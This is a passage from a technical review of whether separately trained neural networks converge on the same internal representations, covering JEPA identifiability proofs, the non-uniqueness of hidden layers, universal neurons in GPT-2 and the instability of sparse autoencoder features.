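A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give similar vectors to two inputs that count as views of the same thing. For images, the views are often two crops of one photograph. A network could do this by giving every input the same vector, so the loss includes a second term that keeps the vectors spread out.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove that JEPAs trained separately on different modalities can learn the same representation up to one rotation. Their idealised world has a finite number of states, and each modality shows every state in its own way, again without losing information. A pairing rule π(z, z′) gives the probability that the states z and z′ form a positive pair. The proof has much in common with the one by Huh and colleagues:

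1. Each photograph corresponds to one state, so a network that turns photographs into vectors is also a function from states to vectors. The same goes for captions.
2. Written in terms of states, the loss depends only on π and on how the vectors spread out. If the two modalities share the same π, their networks minimise exactly the same loss.
3. If every solution with the lowest loss is a rotation of one particular solution, the two networks must differ by a rotation.

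Almost everything depends on the "if" in step 3. Balestriero and LeCun prove it for a loss that uses the squared distance between the two views and requires whitened outputs, meaning that every output neuron has mean zero and variance one and no two are correlated. The solution then comes from the matrix

K<sub>zz′</sub> = π(z, z′) / √(p(z)p(z′))

where p(z) is the probability of state z. An eigenvector of K is a list of numbers, one for each state, that K only multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. One eigenvector carries no information about the state. Leaving that one out, a network with k output neurons learns the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. This solution is unique up to rotation if the k-th of these eigenvalues is strictly larger than the next one, a condition called a spectral gap.

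The world of sea, boat, road and bus shows what happens without a gap. If the co-occurrence table supplies the positive pairs, the three relevant eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A network with one output neuron separates sea and boat from road and bus, and only the sign can vary. With two output neurons, the tied eigenvalues allow different solutions. One network can use the extra neuron to separate sea from boat and give road and bus the same vector, while another can separate road from bus and give sea and boat the same vector. Both have the lowest possible loss, and no rotation turns one into the other. With three output neurons, the solution is unique again. Whether the objective fixes the representation therefore depends on the number of output neurons, which is part of the architecture.

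Exact ties are unlikely in real data, but small gaps also cause trouble if the modalities have slightly different pairing rules. Balestriero and LeCun prove that the root-mean-square distance between two whitened representations, after the best rotation, is at most

(2√2 / δ) × ‖K<sub>1</sub> − K<sub>2</sub>‖

where δ is the spectral gap of the second matrix and ‖K<sub>1</sub> − K<sub>2</sub>‖ is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two matrices' entries. Halving the gap doubles the bound. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual distance never exceeded 18% of their bound, so real disagreement may be much smaller than the bound allows.

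The experiments in the same study use a different objective, LeJEPA, which pushes the outputs towards a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with equal spread in all directions. Balestriero and LeCun list uniqueness for this objective as an assumption and do not prove it. They also state that none of their experiments meets all the theorem's conditions.

### The Gaussian condition

An earlier result covers LeJEPA in a particular kind of world. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, assume N independent latent variables, each with a Gaussian distribution. The first view shows the state z and the second shows

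z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two states. They prove that a network with N output neurons and Gaussian outputs reaches the lowest loss only if its output is a rotation of z.

The reason is that bending a variable makes it less stable from one view to the next. Any output neuron's response to z splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, which account for shares w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub>, w<sub>3</sub> and so on of its variance. The correlation between the neuron's values for the two views is

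w<sub>1</sub>ρ + w<sub>2</sub>ρ² + w<sub>3</sub>ρ³ + …

If ρ is 0.9, a purely linear neuron has a correlation of 0.9, while one that is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855. The loss is lowest when the correlation is highest, so training favours the linear solution.

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for worlds in which the latent variables are independent, both views have the same distribution, and the second view equals some function of the first plus independent noise. If every whitened solution with the lowest loss is linear in z, the latent variables must be Gaussian. For other distributions, the most stable feature of a latent variable still changes monotonically with that variable, but not linearly.

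If two modalities show the same Gaussian world without losing information, the network trained on each one recovers the same latent variables up to a rotation, so the two networks also match up to a rotation. This gives the uniqueness that Balestriero and LeCun assume for LeJEPA, but only for Gaussian worlds and for networks with exactly as many output neurons as latent variables. Nobody knows how many latent variables underlie a collection of photographs, or whether they are Gaussian.

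This objective constrains the representations even of networks whose loss is only close to the minimum, unlike cross-entropy in the examples by Nielsen and colleagues. If the outputs are exactly whitened and the loss is δ above its minimum, the expected squared distance between the output and some rotation of z is at most D + D², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)). For ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.018, the bound is 0.11, compared with a variance of 1 for each latent variable. Whether near-optimal training is enough to determine the representation therefore depends on the objective and on the world that produces the data.

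### Pairing captions changes what a network learns

Balestriero and LeCun's theorem suggests that training on good views could increase alignment between text and images. Good views, in their terms, are two observations of the same scene, such as two differently worded captions of one photograph. Bad views are two altered copies of a single observation, such as one caption with different words hidden. Because these copies share the caption's wording as well as the scene, a network trained on them may use some of its output to represent wording, which no image network can match.

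The experiment used 29,000 photographs with five captions each. All the text networks were of the same type and had 33 million parameters. mKNN with k = 10 measured how similar each one was to a separately trained image network on 1,000 test pairs, for which the score expected by chance is 0.01.

| Training of the text network | mKNN |
|---|---|
| JEPA, two or more captions of one photograph | 0.062 |
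| JEPA, altered copies of one caption | 0.047 |
| Next-token prediction, one caption at a time | 0.042 |
| Next-token prediction, two captions of one photograph in a row | 0.043 |

The two JEPAs used the same captions, architecture and loss. They differed only in which inputs were paired, yet their alignment with images differed by about a third. Training a next-token model on two captions of the same photograph together barely improved its alignment, so having grouped captions in the training text does not explain the gain.

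Using video, the researchers varied the training pairs for both text and images. With good views for both, meaning different captions of a clip and different frames of it, mKNN was 0.067. It was 0.059 with good views for text only, 0.043 for images only, and 0.039 for neither. DINOv2, which learned from crops of single photographs, agreed more with an image network trained on crops (0.144) than with one trained on different frames (0.132). Agreement therefore depends on whether two networks learned from similar pairs, as the theorem would suggest, as well as on whether the pairs are good.

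At a larger scale, Balestriero and LeCun trained text networks with 109 million parameters on texts about images from the web. On the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs that Huh and colleagues used, the JEPA with good views reached an mKNN of 0.109 with DINOv2 after 21.6 million training samples. Next-token prediction reached 0.111 after 900 million samples, about 42 times as many. After 900 million samples, the JEPA reached 0.184. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with over 600 times as many parameters, reached 0.154.

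The factor of 42 is uncertain because Balestriero and LeCun did not measure the next-token network at earlier points, so it may have reached a similar score with fewer samples. Each JEPA sample also contains three texts, which reduces the factor to 14 if one counts tokens. The two runs used different learning rates and batch sizes, and they tuned the settings only for good views. A comparison at equal numbers of samples is more informative. With 33 million parameters and 21.6 million samples, the JEPA scored 0.108 and next-token prediction scored 0.071.

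The good views also contain information from images. For the web data, an image captioner that uses a version of CLIP wrote two of the three texts about each picture. When the researchers instead paired the picture's original web text with a paraphrase produced from that text alone, alignment was 0.060 instead of 0.107. The text network never receives a picture, but its training texts are grouped using information from people or models that did. The other text networks trained on these texts had the same captions without the grouping, so the comparison between kinds of pairs is still valid, but the comparison with Qwen2.5-72B is less evenly matched.

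Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-token prediction is a JEPA with bad views, because it pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, and both share the author's style. They show that its loss has a similar form, with one term that rewards a match and another that prevents collapse. But their theorem about wording does not cover next-token prediction, so they treat its weaker alignment as a prediction to test. Like Roeder and colleagues, they find that next-token prediction can determine the representation at best up to a linear map, not up to a rotation.

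In these results, the objective alone does not determine the representation. The same loss on the same texts produces different representations depending on the pairs, which reflect a decision about which observations belong together. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, under their conditions, sharing this decision is enough for the representations of two modalities to agree. Their proof does not cover existing vision and language models, which do not share it, so it does not show that these models will agree as they grow.

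### Conditions the proofs have in common

The results about different modalities assume that each observation reveals the full state of the world, and Reizinger and colleagues assume the same of each input. Captions leave out part of that state. Balestriero and LeCun can account for the missing information only indirectly, as a mismatch between pairing rules. Roeder and colleagues do not need to assume that inputs reveal the full state, but only because they compare networks that receive the same inputs.

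All the exact results also concern networks at the lowest possible loss with unlimited data, and none shows that training will reach that loss. Klindt and colleagues bound the error of a network that comes close to it in a Gaussian world, but for classifiers and language models, a low loss alone does not guarantee such a bound. If networks trained in practice still agree, the optimiser or the architecture may be part of the explanation.

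Finally, each result covers only the vectors that enter the loss directly, such as those from a language model's last hidden layer. Nielsen and colleagues call the identifiability of earlier layers an open problem.

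## Do a network's outputs determine its inner layers?

A network's outputs do not generally determine its inner layers. The loss affects an early layer only through the later layers, which can often exactly cancel a change to it. The theorems about classifiers and language models avoid this problem because they cover only the last hidden layer.

### One function, two hidden layers

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by a matrix W<sub>1</sub> to get the hidden activations, then multiplies those by a matrix W<sub>2</sub> to get the output. Its output therefore depends only on the product W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>. For any invertible matrix G,

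W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub> = (W<sub>2</sub>G<sup>−1</sup>)(GW<sub>1</sub>)

Replacing W<sub>1</sub> with GW<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub> with W<sub>2</sub>G<sup>−1</sup> doesn't change the output for any input, so the loss stays the same. But the hidden activations change from h to Gh, which usually changes the kernel unless G is a rotation or reflection.

Suppose the task is to multiply the first of two numbers by 4 and leave the second unchanged. The training inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Network P solves the task with the same matrix in both layers. Network Q is what P becomes if G has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1).

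| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of W<sub>1</sub> | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 2), (0, 1) |
| Rows of W<sub>2</sub> | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (2, −4), (0, 1) |
| Rows of W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub> | (4, 0), (0, 1) | (4, 0), (0, 1) |
| Hidden activations for (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Hidden activations for (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Kernel for these two inputs | (4, 0), (0, 1) | (4, 4), (4, 5) |

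The hidden vectors for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular in P and 27° apart in Q. The nearest neighbour of (0, 1) is (0, −1) in P and (1, 0) in Q. Over all four inputs, the CKA between the two hidden layers is 0.60, while CCA is 1 because G is a linear map.

The two small networks that compare pixels gave different answers to grey pixels, so we could tell them apart with a new input. But P and Q agree on every possible input, so no test of accuracy can distinguish them.

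### Which pressures single out one solution?

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) describe all the solutions that give a two-layer linear network its lowest possible squared error, as long as its hidden layer is not too narrow. They divide these solutions into four families according to what else is as small as possible, measuring size by the sum of the squared entries.

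| Family | What is also as small as possible | Kernel of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost free |
| Least-squares | The overall map W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub> | Almost free |
| Minimum representation norm | The hidden activations and W<sub>2</sub> together | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | W<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub> together | Unique |

Braun and colleagues illustrated the freedom in the first two families with a task in which a network learns the positions of items in a hierarchy. They found a solution whose hidden activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. In the last two families, only a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer remains free, so each has a unique kernel, but the two kernels generally differ. In the hierarchy task, the minimum-representation-norm kernel reflects only how close items are in the hierarchy, while the minimum-weight-norm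 kernel also reflects similarities between the inputs. The two kernels coincide if the inputs are whitened.

The first two families also allow changes that no invertible matrix can produce. If part of the input is irrelevant to the task, a wide hidden layer can still represent it, even though the second layer doesn't use it. The activations of a network that keeps this part can then predict those of a network that discards it, but not the other way round. In simulations, how well a linear regression predicted one network's hidden layer from another's depended mainly on the networks' families, and much less on whether they computed the same function.

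Training might still favour one family if its members had a practical advantage. Braun and colleagues examined three possibilities: accuracy on new data, robustness to noise in the inputs and robustness to noise in the weights. Accuracy on new data depends only on the overall map, so it does not fix the kernel. For P and Q, we can calculate the effects of noise by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input number or each weight and averaging the errors over the four inputs.

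| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error without noise | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error with noisy inputs | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Squared error with noisy weights | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Sum of squared weights | 10 | 30 |

Input noise passes through the product W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>, which is the same in both networks, so it changes their outputs equally. But W<sub>2</sub> multiplies any noise in W<sub>1</sub>, and noise in W<sub>2</sub> multiplies the hidden activations, so larger weights and activations increase the output error. P has the smallest possible sum of squared weights for this task, and every other solution with that sum has the same kernel as P. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that robustness to input noise selects the least-squares family, whose kernel is almost unconstrained, while robustness to weight noise selects the minimum-representation-norm family, whose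 kernel is unique.

Networks with nonlinear neurons have less of this freedom. If the hidden neurons replace negative totals with zero, the exchange between layers works in general only when G reorders the neurons or multiplies them by positive numbers. Other changes are still possible, such as duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or adding neurons that have no effect on later layers. Braun and colleagues trained such a network, with 1,024 hidden neurons, to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered it until the hidden activations for 1,024 images together looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. They also tested changes that preserve the outputs exactly. Noise in the weights generally harmed the altered networks more than the originals, as in the linear case.

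If training picked solutions at random from the first two families, separately trained networks would rarely have similar kernels. Braun and colleagues therefore suggest that networks may share representations because something in training, such as a method that favours small weights, pushes them towards solutions that are robust to weight noise. They call this pressure an inductive bias and warn that, without evidence for it, similar function does not imply similar representation.

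### How the optimiser can choose

Training can lead to P even without a penalty on large weights. Gradient flow, an idealised optimiser that takes infinitely small steps on the average loss, never changes the matrix W<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup>W<sub>2</sub> − W<sub>1</sub>W<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>. This matrix is zero for P, while for Q its entries range from −10 to 16. If the initial weights are close to zero, the matrix starts close to zero and stays there, so a run that reaches zero loss ends with almost the same kernel as P. Gradient flow reaches Q only if the initial weights already give the matrix the same value as Q does.

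Stochastic gradient descent can remove this dependence on the starting point. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) explain a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) about deep linear networks. Each network has a stack of trainable matrices between two fixed invertible matrices, which stand for the rest of a larger architecture. The two networks may differ in depth and width, and each may receive its own invertible linear transformation of the inputs, as a simple model of different modalities. Both networks must produce the same labels, which contain random noise. Under these conditions, the theorem implies that every layer of one network has the same representation as every layer of the other, up to rotation and overall scale.

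Ziyin and Chuang stress that most solutions with the lowest loss do not have this property, by the same argument that turned P into Q. The selection comes from the way stochastic gradient descent works:

1. It takes steps of finite size, each based on a few examples. Earlier research found that this is approximately equivalent to minimising the loss plus a small penalty, the average squared size of the gradient for a single example.
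2. All solutions with the lowest loss tie on the first term, so the penalty decides between them.
3. For a two-layer network with input x, hidden activations h and remaining error e, the squared gradient is proportional to

‖e‖²‖h‖² + ‖W<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup>e‖²‖x‖²

4. Making h smaller requires larger weights in W<sub>2</sub> to keep the output the same. The best compromise is unique up to a rotation of the hidden layer.

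If the label noise is independent and equally strong in both outputs, this penalty is three times as large for Q as for P. The penalty is then a weighted sum of the two quantities that define Braun and colleagues' minimum-representation-norm family, so both criteria select the same kernel up to scale. Without label noise, the error e is zero for every example at the lowest loss, so the penalty is zero for both P and Q.

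The theorem concerns networks that minimise the approximate objective in step 1, in the limit of small steps. It doesn't prove that an actual training run reaches such a network, although Ziyin and Chuang report that experiments with deep linear networks confirmed the result. They list six ways in which the agreement can break down:

- **Weight decay.** This common technique shrinks the weights during training. It makes the hidden layers depend on how each network receives its inputs.
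- **Gradient flow.** Without finite steps, the result depends on the initial weights.
- **Transformed labels.** If the two networks have to output different linear transformations of the same labels, their hidden layers differ. Ziyin and Chuang describe this as an untested prediction.
- **Incomplete training.** A run can get stuck at a saddle point, where the loss is flat but not at its lowest.
- **Different information.** Each network's inputs may contain features that the other's lack and that affect the labels.
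- **Steps that are too large.** The shared solution can lie where the loss curves so sharply that the optimiser cannot settle there.

The proof also requires the remaining errors to be independent of the inputs, which fails if the true relationship is not linear.

Braun and colleagues found that small weights, which weight decay favors, make the kernel unique. The apparent contradiction arises because that kernel is unique only for a given set of inputs. Suppose a second network has to solve the same task as P, but its second input number is multiplied by 4. With the smallest possible weights, the first network's hidden vector for the original input (1, 0) is twice as long as its hidden vector for (0, 1), while in the second network the two are equally long. The gradient penalty would give a ratio of two to one in both networks, because it depends on the size of the hidden activations and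 not directly on the size of W<sub>1</sub>.

Several of the conditions on the list are common in practice. Developers often use weight decay, and vision and language models usually have to produce different outputs, so the theorem doesn't explain why their representations partly agree. The linear model also lacks a basic property of deep networks, because all its layers have the same representation. Ziyin and Chuang note that its intermediate layers do little meaningful computation. In trained image networks, the layers differ enough for CKA to tell them apart.

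The theorem is still a useful example of convergence without the causes that Huh and colleagues proposed, such as a bias towards simple functions. All the solutions compute the same function, so neither its simplicity nor its accuracy can explain the choice among them.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares nonlinear networks that produce nearly the same outputs but were found in different ways. Each network draws a single picture. It receives a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Plotting a hidden neuron's activation for every pixel also gives a picture, which shows the neuron's complete behaviour over the image.

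The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated them to produce the next generation. There was no target picture. Kumar and colleagues took the networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and converted each into an equivalent network with standard layers. For each picture, they then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it to reproduce the picture with 100,000 steps of gradient descent.

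The two skulls look the same, but the networks' hidden layers differ greatly. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetrical only at the output layer, and neurons in earlier layers show irregular patches that look little like a skull.

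Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing some weights makes the skull wink or open its mouth. Changing the trained network's weights distorts the picture and usually breaks its symmetry. The researchers call the evolved network's organisation a unified factored representation, because it encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation.

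The trained network does not seem to contain the same features in rotated form, because the difference remained when Kumar and colleagues looked at the principal components of each layer and when they changed the weights in random directions. A rotation also preserves distances, so it cannot relate two layers if mirrored pixels have nearly the same activations in one and very different activations in the other. Networks with only standard neurons were also fractured, so unusual neurons are not the cause.

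The comparison shows that two good solutions can have very different internals, but it gives little evidence of how often training by the same method produces such differences. Two networks trained by gradient descent could both be fractured and still resemble each other on a measure such as CKA. The mechanism that Ziyin and Chuang describe also could have had little effect in this experiment. Every training step used all the pixels, and the networks could fit the picture almost perfectly, so the errors on which the gradient penalty depends nearly vanished.

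The way a network reaches a solution may matter more than the type of algorithm. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything that looked like a skull, and later generations inherited it. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Woolley and Stanley, who used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm but gave it Picbreeder pictures as explicit targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the original Picbreeder networks.

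Architecture also affects which features a network learns. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's pattern of connections, gave the remaining weights new random values and trained them by gradient descent. Some symmetrical features emerged. They also repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others and retrained the rest, which reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features more symmetrical. To score the networks, they changed each weight slightly and asked a vision–language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Three other methods that kept the same number of weights scored zero on all three pictures, and the best depth was different for each picture. The score depends on another model's judgement, so the comparisons are more informative than the exact values.

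Because of these internal differences, networks with the same outputs can respond differently to further training. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied networks that compute the absolute value of a number. A network built by hand can use one weight for the slope on both sides of zero, while a trained network usually handles the two sides separately. They repeatedly trained both kinds of network on a new slope and then on the original one, using only positive numbers, and then measured the error on negative numbers. The hand-built networks forgot much less, provided that the new slope was not too far from the original.

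### Would large networks differ in the same way?

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that findings from a network that draws one skull may not apply to language models. For a network that had to draw trillions of skulls, representing symmetry once might be easier than learning the two sides of every picture separately. Large models also have different architectures, which could reduce the problem or make it worse.

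We have other reasons to expect more agreement among large networks. Cao and Yamins argue that harder tasks leave fewer solutions, and drawing one picture is an easy task. It also resembles memorisation, because the network sees every pixel during training and never has to generalise. Morcos and colleagues found less agreement among networks that memorise. We may therefore have reason to expect unusually large differences between networks that draw the skull.

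Kumar and colleagues reply that a large model can also perform well while remaining fractured. Their evidence comes partly from behaviour. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but we cannot tell from its answers alone whether it learned one general method of adding or enough separate methods to cover both cases.

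### What the objective would have to include

Networks P and Q compute the same function, so a loss computed only from their outputs has the same value for both. More data or a harder task can rule out other functions but cannot distinguish between two networks that compute the same one. An objective that fixes the inner layers must therefore include something that depends on the weights or the hidden activations.

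Weight decay meets this requirement, and researchers often write it as a term in the loss. The gradient penalty of stochastic gradient descent also meets it, but this penalty comes from the optimiser and does not appear in the written loss. If we counted it as part of the objective, the objective would fix the inner layers of Ziyin and Chuang's linear networks, but we would have to study the optimiser to know what the objective was.

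Researchers can also deliberately add a term for the hidden layers to the training objective. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train a second network to compress the hidden activations of the first, and reward the first for activations that are easy to compress. With this term, a network trained to draw the Picbreeder butterfly produced nearly the same picture as before but had more regular hidden layers. In a small transformer that learned division modulo 97, using the term alongside weight decay reduced the median number of training steps needed to solve new problems by a factor of about 12. The term does not specify a particular representation in advance, though, because the reward depends on what the second network learns from the first.

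Even an objective that depends directly on the weights may determine a layer's representation only for a given architecture. On the task that P solves, weight decay makes a two-layer network's hidden vector for (1, 0) twice as long as its hidden vector for (0, 1). In a four-layer network trained with the same objective and data, the vector for (1, 0) in the first hidden layer is only 1.4 times as long as the one for (0, 1).

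## Do separately trained networks share neurons and features?

Two layers can have the same kernel even if no neuron in one behaves like any neuron in the other. We therefore can't tell from the high similarity scores between networks of the same modality whether those networks share smaller parts. Researchers have looked for such parts among single neurons and among features extracted from many neurons at once. In small language models that differ only in their seed, between 1% and 5% of neurons have close counterparts. The figure for features is uncertain, because the usual extraction method gives partly different features each time researchers run it on the same network.

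### One space, different neurons

Suppose a layer in each of two networks encodes two unrelated properties of a picture, its brightness a and its sharpness b, each with mean zero and variance one. In network F, one neuron's activation is a and the other's is b. In network G, the two activations are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. G's activations are a rotated and reflected version of F's, so the distances between pictures are the same in both networks, and CKA, RSA and mKNN are all 1. But no neuron in F has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in G.

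The correlations can be much lower in wider layers. If d neurons encode d unrelated properties, and each neuron in G mixes all of them equally, every correlation between the two layers has size 1/√d. This size is 0.5 for 4 neurons and 0.03 for 1,024, even though the kernels still match exactly.

Training doesn't necessarily produce such mixtures. Replacing a neuron's negative totals with zero affects that neuron's axis differently from other directions, so separately trained networks might end up using the same axes. Researchers have to compare individual neurons to find out.

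### Counterparts in image networks

Li and colleagues ran the same photographs through their image classifiers, which differed only in their initial weights. To pair neurons across networks, they correlated each neuron's activations in one network with those of every neuron in the same layer of another. Correlation does not depend on the size of the activations. They found much the same pairs using mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships.

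Li and colleagues paired the neurons in two ways. One method gave each neuron its most correlated counterpart, even if several neurons shared it. The other gave every neuron a different partner and maximised the total correlation. Both methods produced most of the same strongly correlated pairs, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may cover the same subspace with different numbers of neurons. If one network uses six neurons for human faces and the other uses five, one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth neuron with an almost unrelated partner.

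The share of neurons without a counterpart differed greatly between layers:

| Layer | Neurons in the layer | Share with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 96 | 17% |
| Second | 256 | 37% |
| Third | 384 | 63% |
| Fourth | 384 | 92% |
| Fifth | 256 | 75% |

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of the other network's neurons, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. These sums predicted neurons fairly well using an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. So a neuron that has no single counterpart may still correspond to a small group of neurons in the other network.

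In the three later layers, even a weighted sum of all the neurons in one network predicted the other network's neurons poorly. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks differed there or the fit had failed. Lenc and Vedaldi successfully stitched similar networks together at these depths, which suggests that the networks still had much in common. But stitching needs only the information that helps predict the labels, while Li and colleagues tried to predict every neuron.

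### Matches between different kinds of vision model

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended the search to eight vision models with different architectures and objectives. Five of them process photographs, and three generate pictures from random numbers. The method works as follows:

1. Generate pictures with one of the generators and feed them to the other models.
2. Record each neuron's activation at every position in every picture, and correlate these values between models.
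3. Keep a pair only if each neuron is among the five neurons in its network that correlate best with the other.
4. Combine the pairs that have a neuron of the generator in common, which gives sets of matching neurons across several models.
5. Group sets that respond to the same thing.

The procedure typically found about 50 shared concepts, including contours, the colour red, heads and hands. That is few for networks with thousands of neurons each. The number is also hard to interpret. Step 3 finds some pairs even between unrelated networks, because the most strongly correlated pair always qualifies.

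Using the matched neurons to control an image generator gives better evidence that the matches are real. The researchers recorded how the matched neurons in one model responded to a photograph of a dog. They then adjusted the random input of a second model, a generator that draws cats, until its matched neurons responded the same way. The generator produced a cat in the dog's pose. Neurons from two separately trained networks therefore responded to corresponding body parts, such as the nose and ears, even though the networks had different tasks.

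### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured how often neurons in one language model have close counterparts in another. They compared five GPT-2 medium models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. Networks that differ in more ways should share fewer neurons.

They correlated each neuron in the first version with every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best correlation can be fairly high by chance, so they subtracted a baseline. To compute it, they multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix that approximates a rotation, and treated the results as neurons:

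excess correlation = average over the four other versions of (highest correlation with a neuron − highest correlation with a rotated neuron)

Rotating a layer preserves its geometry, so the excess measures only what is special about single neurons. A low excess does not mean the layers differ in other ways.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold that they admit has no principled basis. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) were universal, compared with 1.3% in Pythia-160m and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. A universal neuron usually had a good match in all four versions, and its strongest and weakest matches differed by an average of 0.105 in correlation.

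Universal neurons tend to have large weights and to be active only rarely. Many of them respond to something that is easy to describe:

- a particular word or part of a word, which is the most common type;
- a letter of the alphabet and, less strongly, tokens that begin with it (18 of the 26 letters have such a neuron);
- the previous token, for example whether it contained a comma;
- the position of a token in the text;
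- a grammatical property, such as negation or the plural;
- a topic, such as medicine or places in Canada.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the universal neurons' outgoing weights to work out what these neurons do. In the later layers, almost all of them raise or lower the probability of some set of next tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. One neuron in the last layer hardly changes which tokens are most likely, but makes the prediction less certain. A neuron one layer earlier has nearly the opposite effect.

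Gurnee and colleagues found that some of this organisation recurs in all five versions when every neuron is counted, not just those with counterparts. From about halfway through each network, neurons that raise the probability of related tokens become more common, and at the very end, neurons that lower it outnumber them. Different networks can therefore have the same kinds of neurons at similar depths even if few individual neurons match.

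A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), examined five GPT-2 models during training. Universal neurons appeared early and increased in number, and over 80% were still universal at the next stage. Removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse. These results suggest that training preserves universal neurons and that the models use them, although removing any neurons with large weights might do some harm.

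Universal neurons make up a smaller share of GPT-2 medium than of GPT-2 small, which might mean that they become rarer as models grow. Gurnee and colleagues leave this open because Pythia-160m does not fit the pattern. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives examples of matching neurons in language models from different families, with about 350 million to 14 billion parameters, so such neurons still exist in larger models, whatever their share.

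### Splitting activations into features

One reason few neurons match may be that neurons are the wrong unit to compare. Many respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. Two networks could then encode the same features but distribute them differently across their neurons.

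Researchers use sparse autoencoders to recover the features. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that breaks an activation vector down into a few parts from a long list of possible ones. Each entry in the list is called a latent. For example, an autoencoder for a layer of Pythia-160m may have 32,768 latents, while the layer's activation vectors have only 768 numbers. A widely used version works like this:

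1. Record the layer's activation vector for each of many tokens.
2. Subtract a learned offset from the vector, then take its inner product with each latent's encoder vector.
3. Keep the k largest results and set all the others to zero.
4. Multiply each remaining result by that latent's decoder vector, and add these up.
5. Adjust the encoder and decoder vectors so that the sum comes closer to the original activation vector.

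In symbols, if a is the activation vector and b the offset,

z = TopK(W(a − b)), â = zD

where the rows of W are the encoder vectors, the rows of D are the decoder vectors, and training makes the difference between a and â small. Ideally, each latent is active for one feature only, and its decoder vector is the direction in which the network encodes that feature.

### One network, two sets of features

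If autoencoders recovered the features a network uses, two autoencoders trained on the same network should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on a layer of Pythia-160m. They trained two autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the initial weights.

Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both runs and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30% were shared.

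Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Such latents can still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest partner in another autoencoder responded to something unrelated. Latents that all the autoencoders shared were usually easier to interpret and tended to be active more often.

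The overlap also depended on how Paulo and Belrose built and trained the autoencoders. It fell when they added latents or allowed more of them to be active at once, and rose with longer training. Overlap was higher for autoencoders that limit activity with a penalty than for those that keep only the k largest activations. Earlier similar studies with fewer latents had reported over 90% agreement on GPT-2.

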